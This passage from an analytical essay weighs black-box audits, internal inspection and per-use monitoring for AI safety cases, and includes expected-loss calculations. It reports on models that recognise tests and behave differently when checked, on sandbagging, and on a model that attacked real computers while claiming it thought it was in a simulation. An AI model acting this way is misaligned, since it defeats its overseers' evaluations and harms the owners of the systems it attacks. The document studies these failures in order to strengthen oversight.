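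Internal inspection provides supporting evidence in these arguments. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, lists it alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of trial use and external testing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on real internal use to address evaluation awareness, since a model can't mistake real work for a test in the same way. It also reran its audits with test awareness suppressed, as it had for Opus 4.6. Some misbehaviour rose modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic admits it has no direct evidence that suppressing test awareness would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. It did not use suppression in its most realistic audits.

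Planting faults can show how much the controls overlap. In Anthropic's most recent exercise of this kind, monitoring caught a fault that the audit had missed, but one fault can't show how often this happens. A developer that planted 50 faults and recorded which controls caught each one could measure m directly, without assuming that the controls are independent.

A safety case also has to establish that its controls were switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document of the same name, reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A classifier can't flag problems in traffic it isn't checking, so the absence of flags is not evidence that this traffic was safe.

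Arguments made of several steps have a different weakness, which is that small doubts about each step add up. In the August report, Anthropic argues that it would probably stop most reversible harm inside the company. The argument assumes that a misbehaving model would try more than once, that many attempts would happen in monitored settings, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then act. If each step has a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. More monitors would not help much if the weak step was the staff response, as it was at OpenAI in June.

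### Whether an audit has to look inside

Casper and colleagues object to purely black-box audits because queries can't rule out a failure, and because a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Someone who understood how a model computes its answers could predict its behaviour on whole classes of untested input. But they concede that such understanding exists only for simple tasks, and that scaling it up is an open problem.

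Cen and Alur defend black-box access largely on practical grounds. A bad output definitely came from the system, whereas the meaning of a pattern in its activations is open to argument. The same test also works on models built in different ways and is easy to repeat after every update. They agree that black-box access won't always be sufficient, and that it can't reveal whether a developer followed good practice or what it intended. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both papers acknowledge that queries leave gaps, but Cen and Alur would add access only where a particular question needs it.

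Konrad and colleagues ask what should entitle somebody to use a model. They call it the "open-box fallacy" to demand that an explanation of the model's internals decide this. They want permission to depend on checks of each use, partly because a model's ability can change sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many kinds of work but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. A manager could not have learned which tasks to give that system from a general statement about its internals.

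They would require six things of each use in a sensitive field:

- a defined domain
- outputs that somebody can check independently
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- a procedure for withdrawing permission

A use that lacks any one of these requirements would not get permission, however well it did on the others. This is better than averaging, which could let a high test score make up for having no appeals process. But the rule records each requirement only as met or not met. A firm could satisfy it with a monitoring plan, a responsible manager and an appeals form, even if none of these would ever detect the bias in its purchasing assistant.

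Much of this system doesn't exist yet either. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US regulator, in which only 62 had documents that included a prospective study to follow the device after release. Medicine is one of the better-regulated fields, so buyers in other fields should not assume that monitoring will make up for weak evidence from before release.

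### Systems that behave differently when someone is checking

A model that behaves differently under test is a difficult case for both positions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes making its test environment realistic enough that models could no longer reliably tell real deployment data from similar tasks run inside it. When asked, however, models could still reliably tell alignment tests from harmless real use, apparently because of the tasks they were given. This kind of recognition is harder to remove, because a test of whether a model will sabotage research has to include an opportunity for sabotage.

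That supports Casper and colleagues' argument. If a model can tell which inputs are tests, ten clean black-box results may not be independent evidence, because the model may have recognized all ten tests. Internal instruments can at least reveal that a model has recognized a test when it doesn't write this down, as Transformer reports they did with Mythos Preview.

Reviewers can still run an informative experiment when they can only read and edit the text. During one of the incidents in which it attacked real computers, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment clearly showed otherwise, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. A reviewer who believed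 the written reasoning might have excused the model. The model's response to the edited transcript was much better evidence, and getting it required control over the model's input but not access to its activations.

Konrad and colleagues have a good answer to models that recognise tests, because monitoring looks at real use. A model that behaves well only in tests will eventually produce bad work, and the firm can then withdraw the model. This works only if somebody recognises the bad work, the damage is reversible, and news of the withdrawal reaches everyone else who uses the same model.

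They admit that models which recognise tests or sandbag can undermine the checks their proposal depends on, and they suggest using a wider range of evaluators. The earlier calculation shows that five evaluators with different methods and inputs could be much better than one, but if the model recognises all their tests equally well, they will all miss the same fault.

Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of hidden objectives, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable one. This gives Casper and colleagues most of what they need for the hardest cases. The two groups still disagree about whether inspection should be required for uses in which outside checks work reasonably well, and the answer should probably depend on the stakes.

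Suppose the firm's assistant has passed red teaming and monitoring, but monitoring catches only what red teaming catches, so the chance of a hidden fault is 4.3%. If the assistant only drafts e-mails that employees read before sending, a fault might cost $10,000. If it can make payments by itself, the same fault might cost $10 million. A clean inspection would lower the chance to 2.6%, which reduces the expected loss by about $170 for the e-mails and about $170,000 for the payments. A $50,000 inspection would therefore be worth buying only for the payments. The firm could also require approval for payments above $1,000, which would reduce the damage from faults that no instrument can find.
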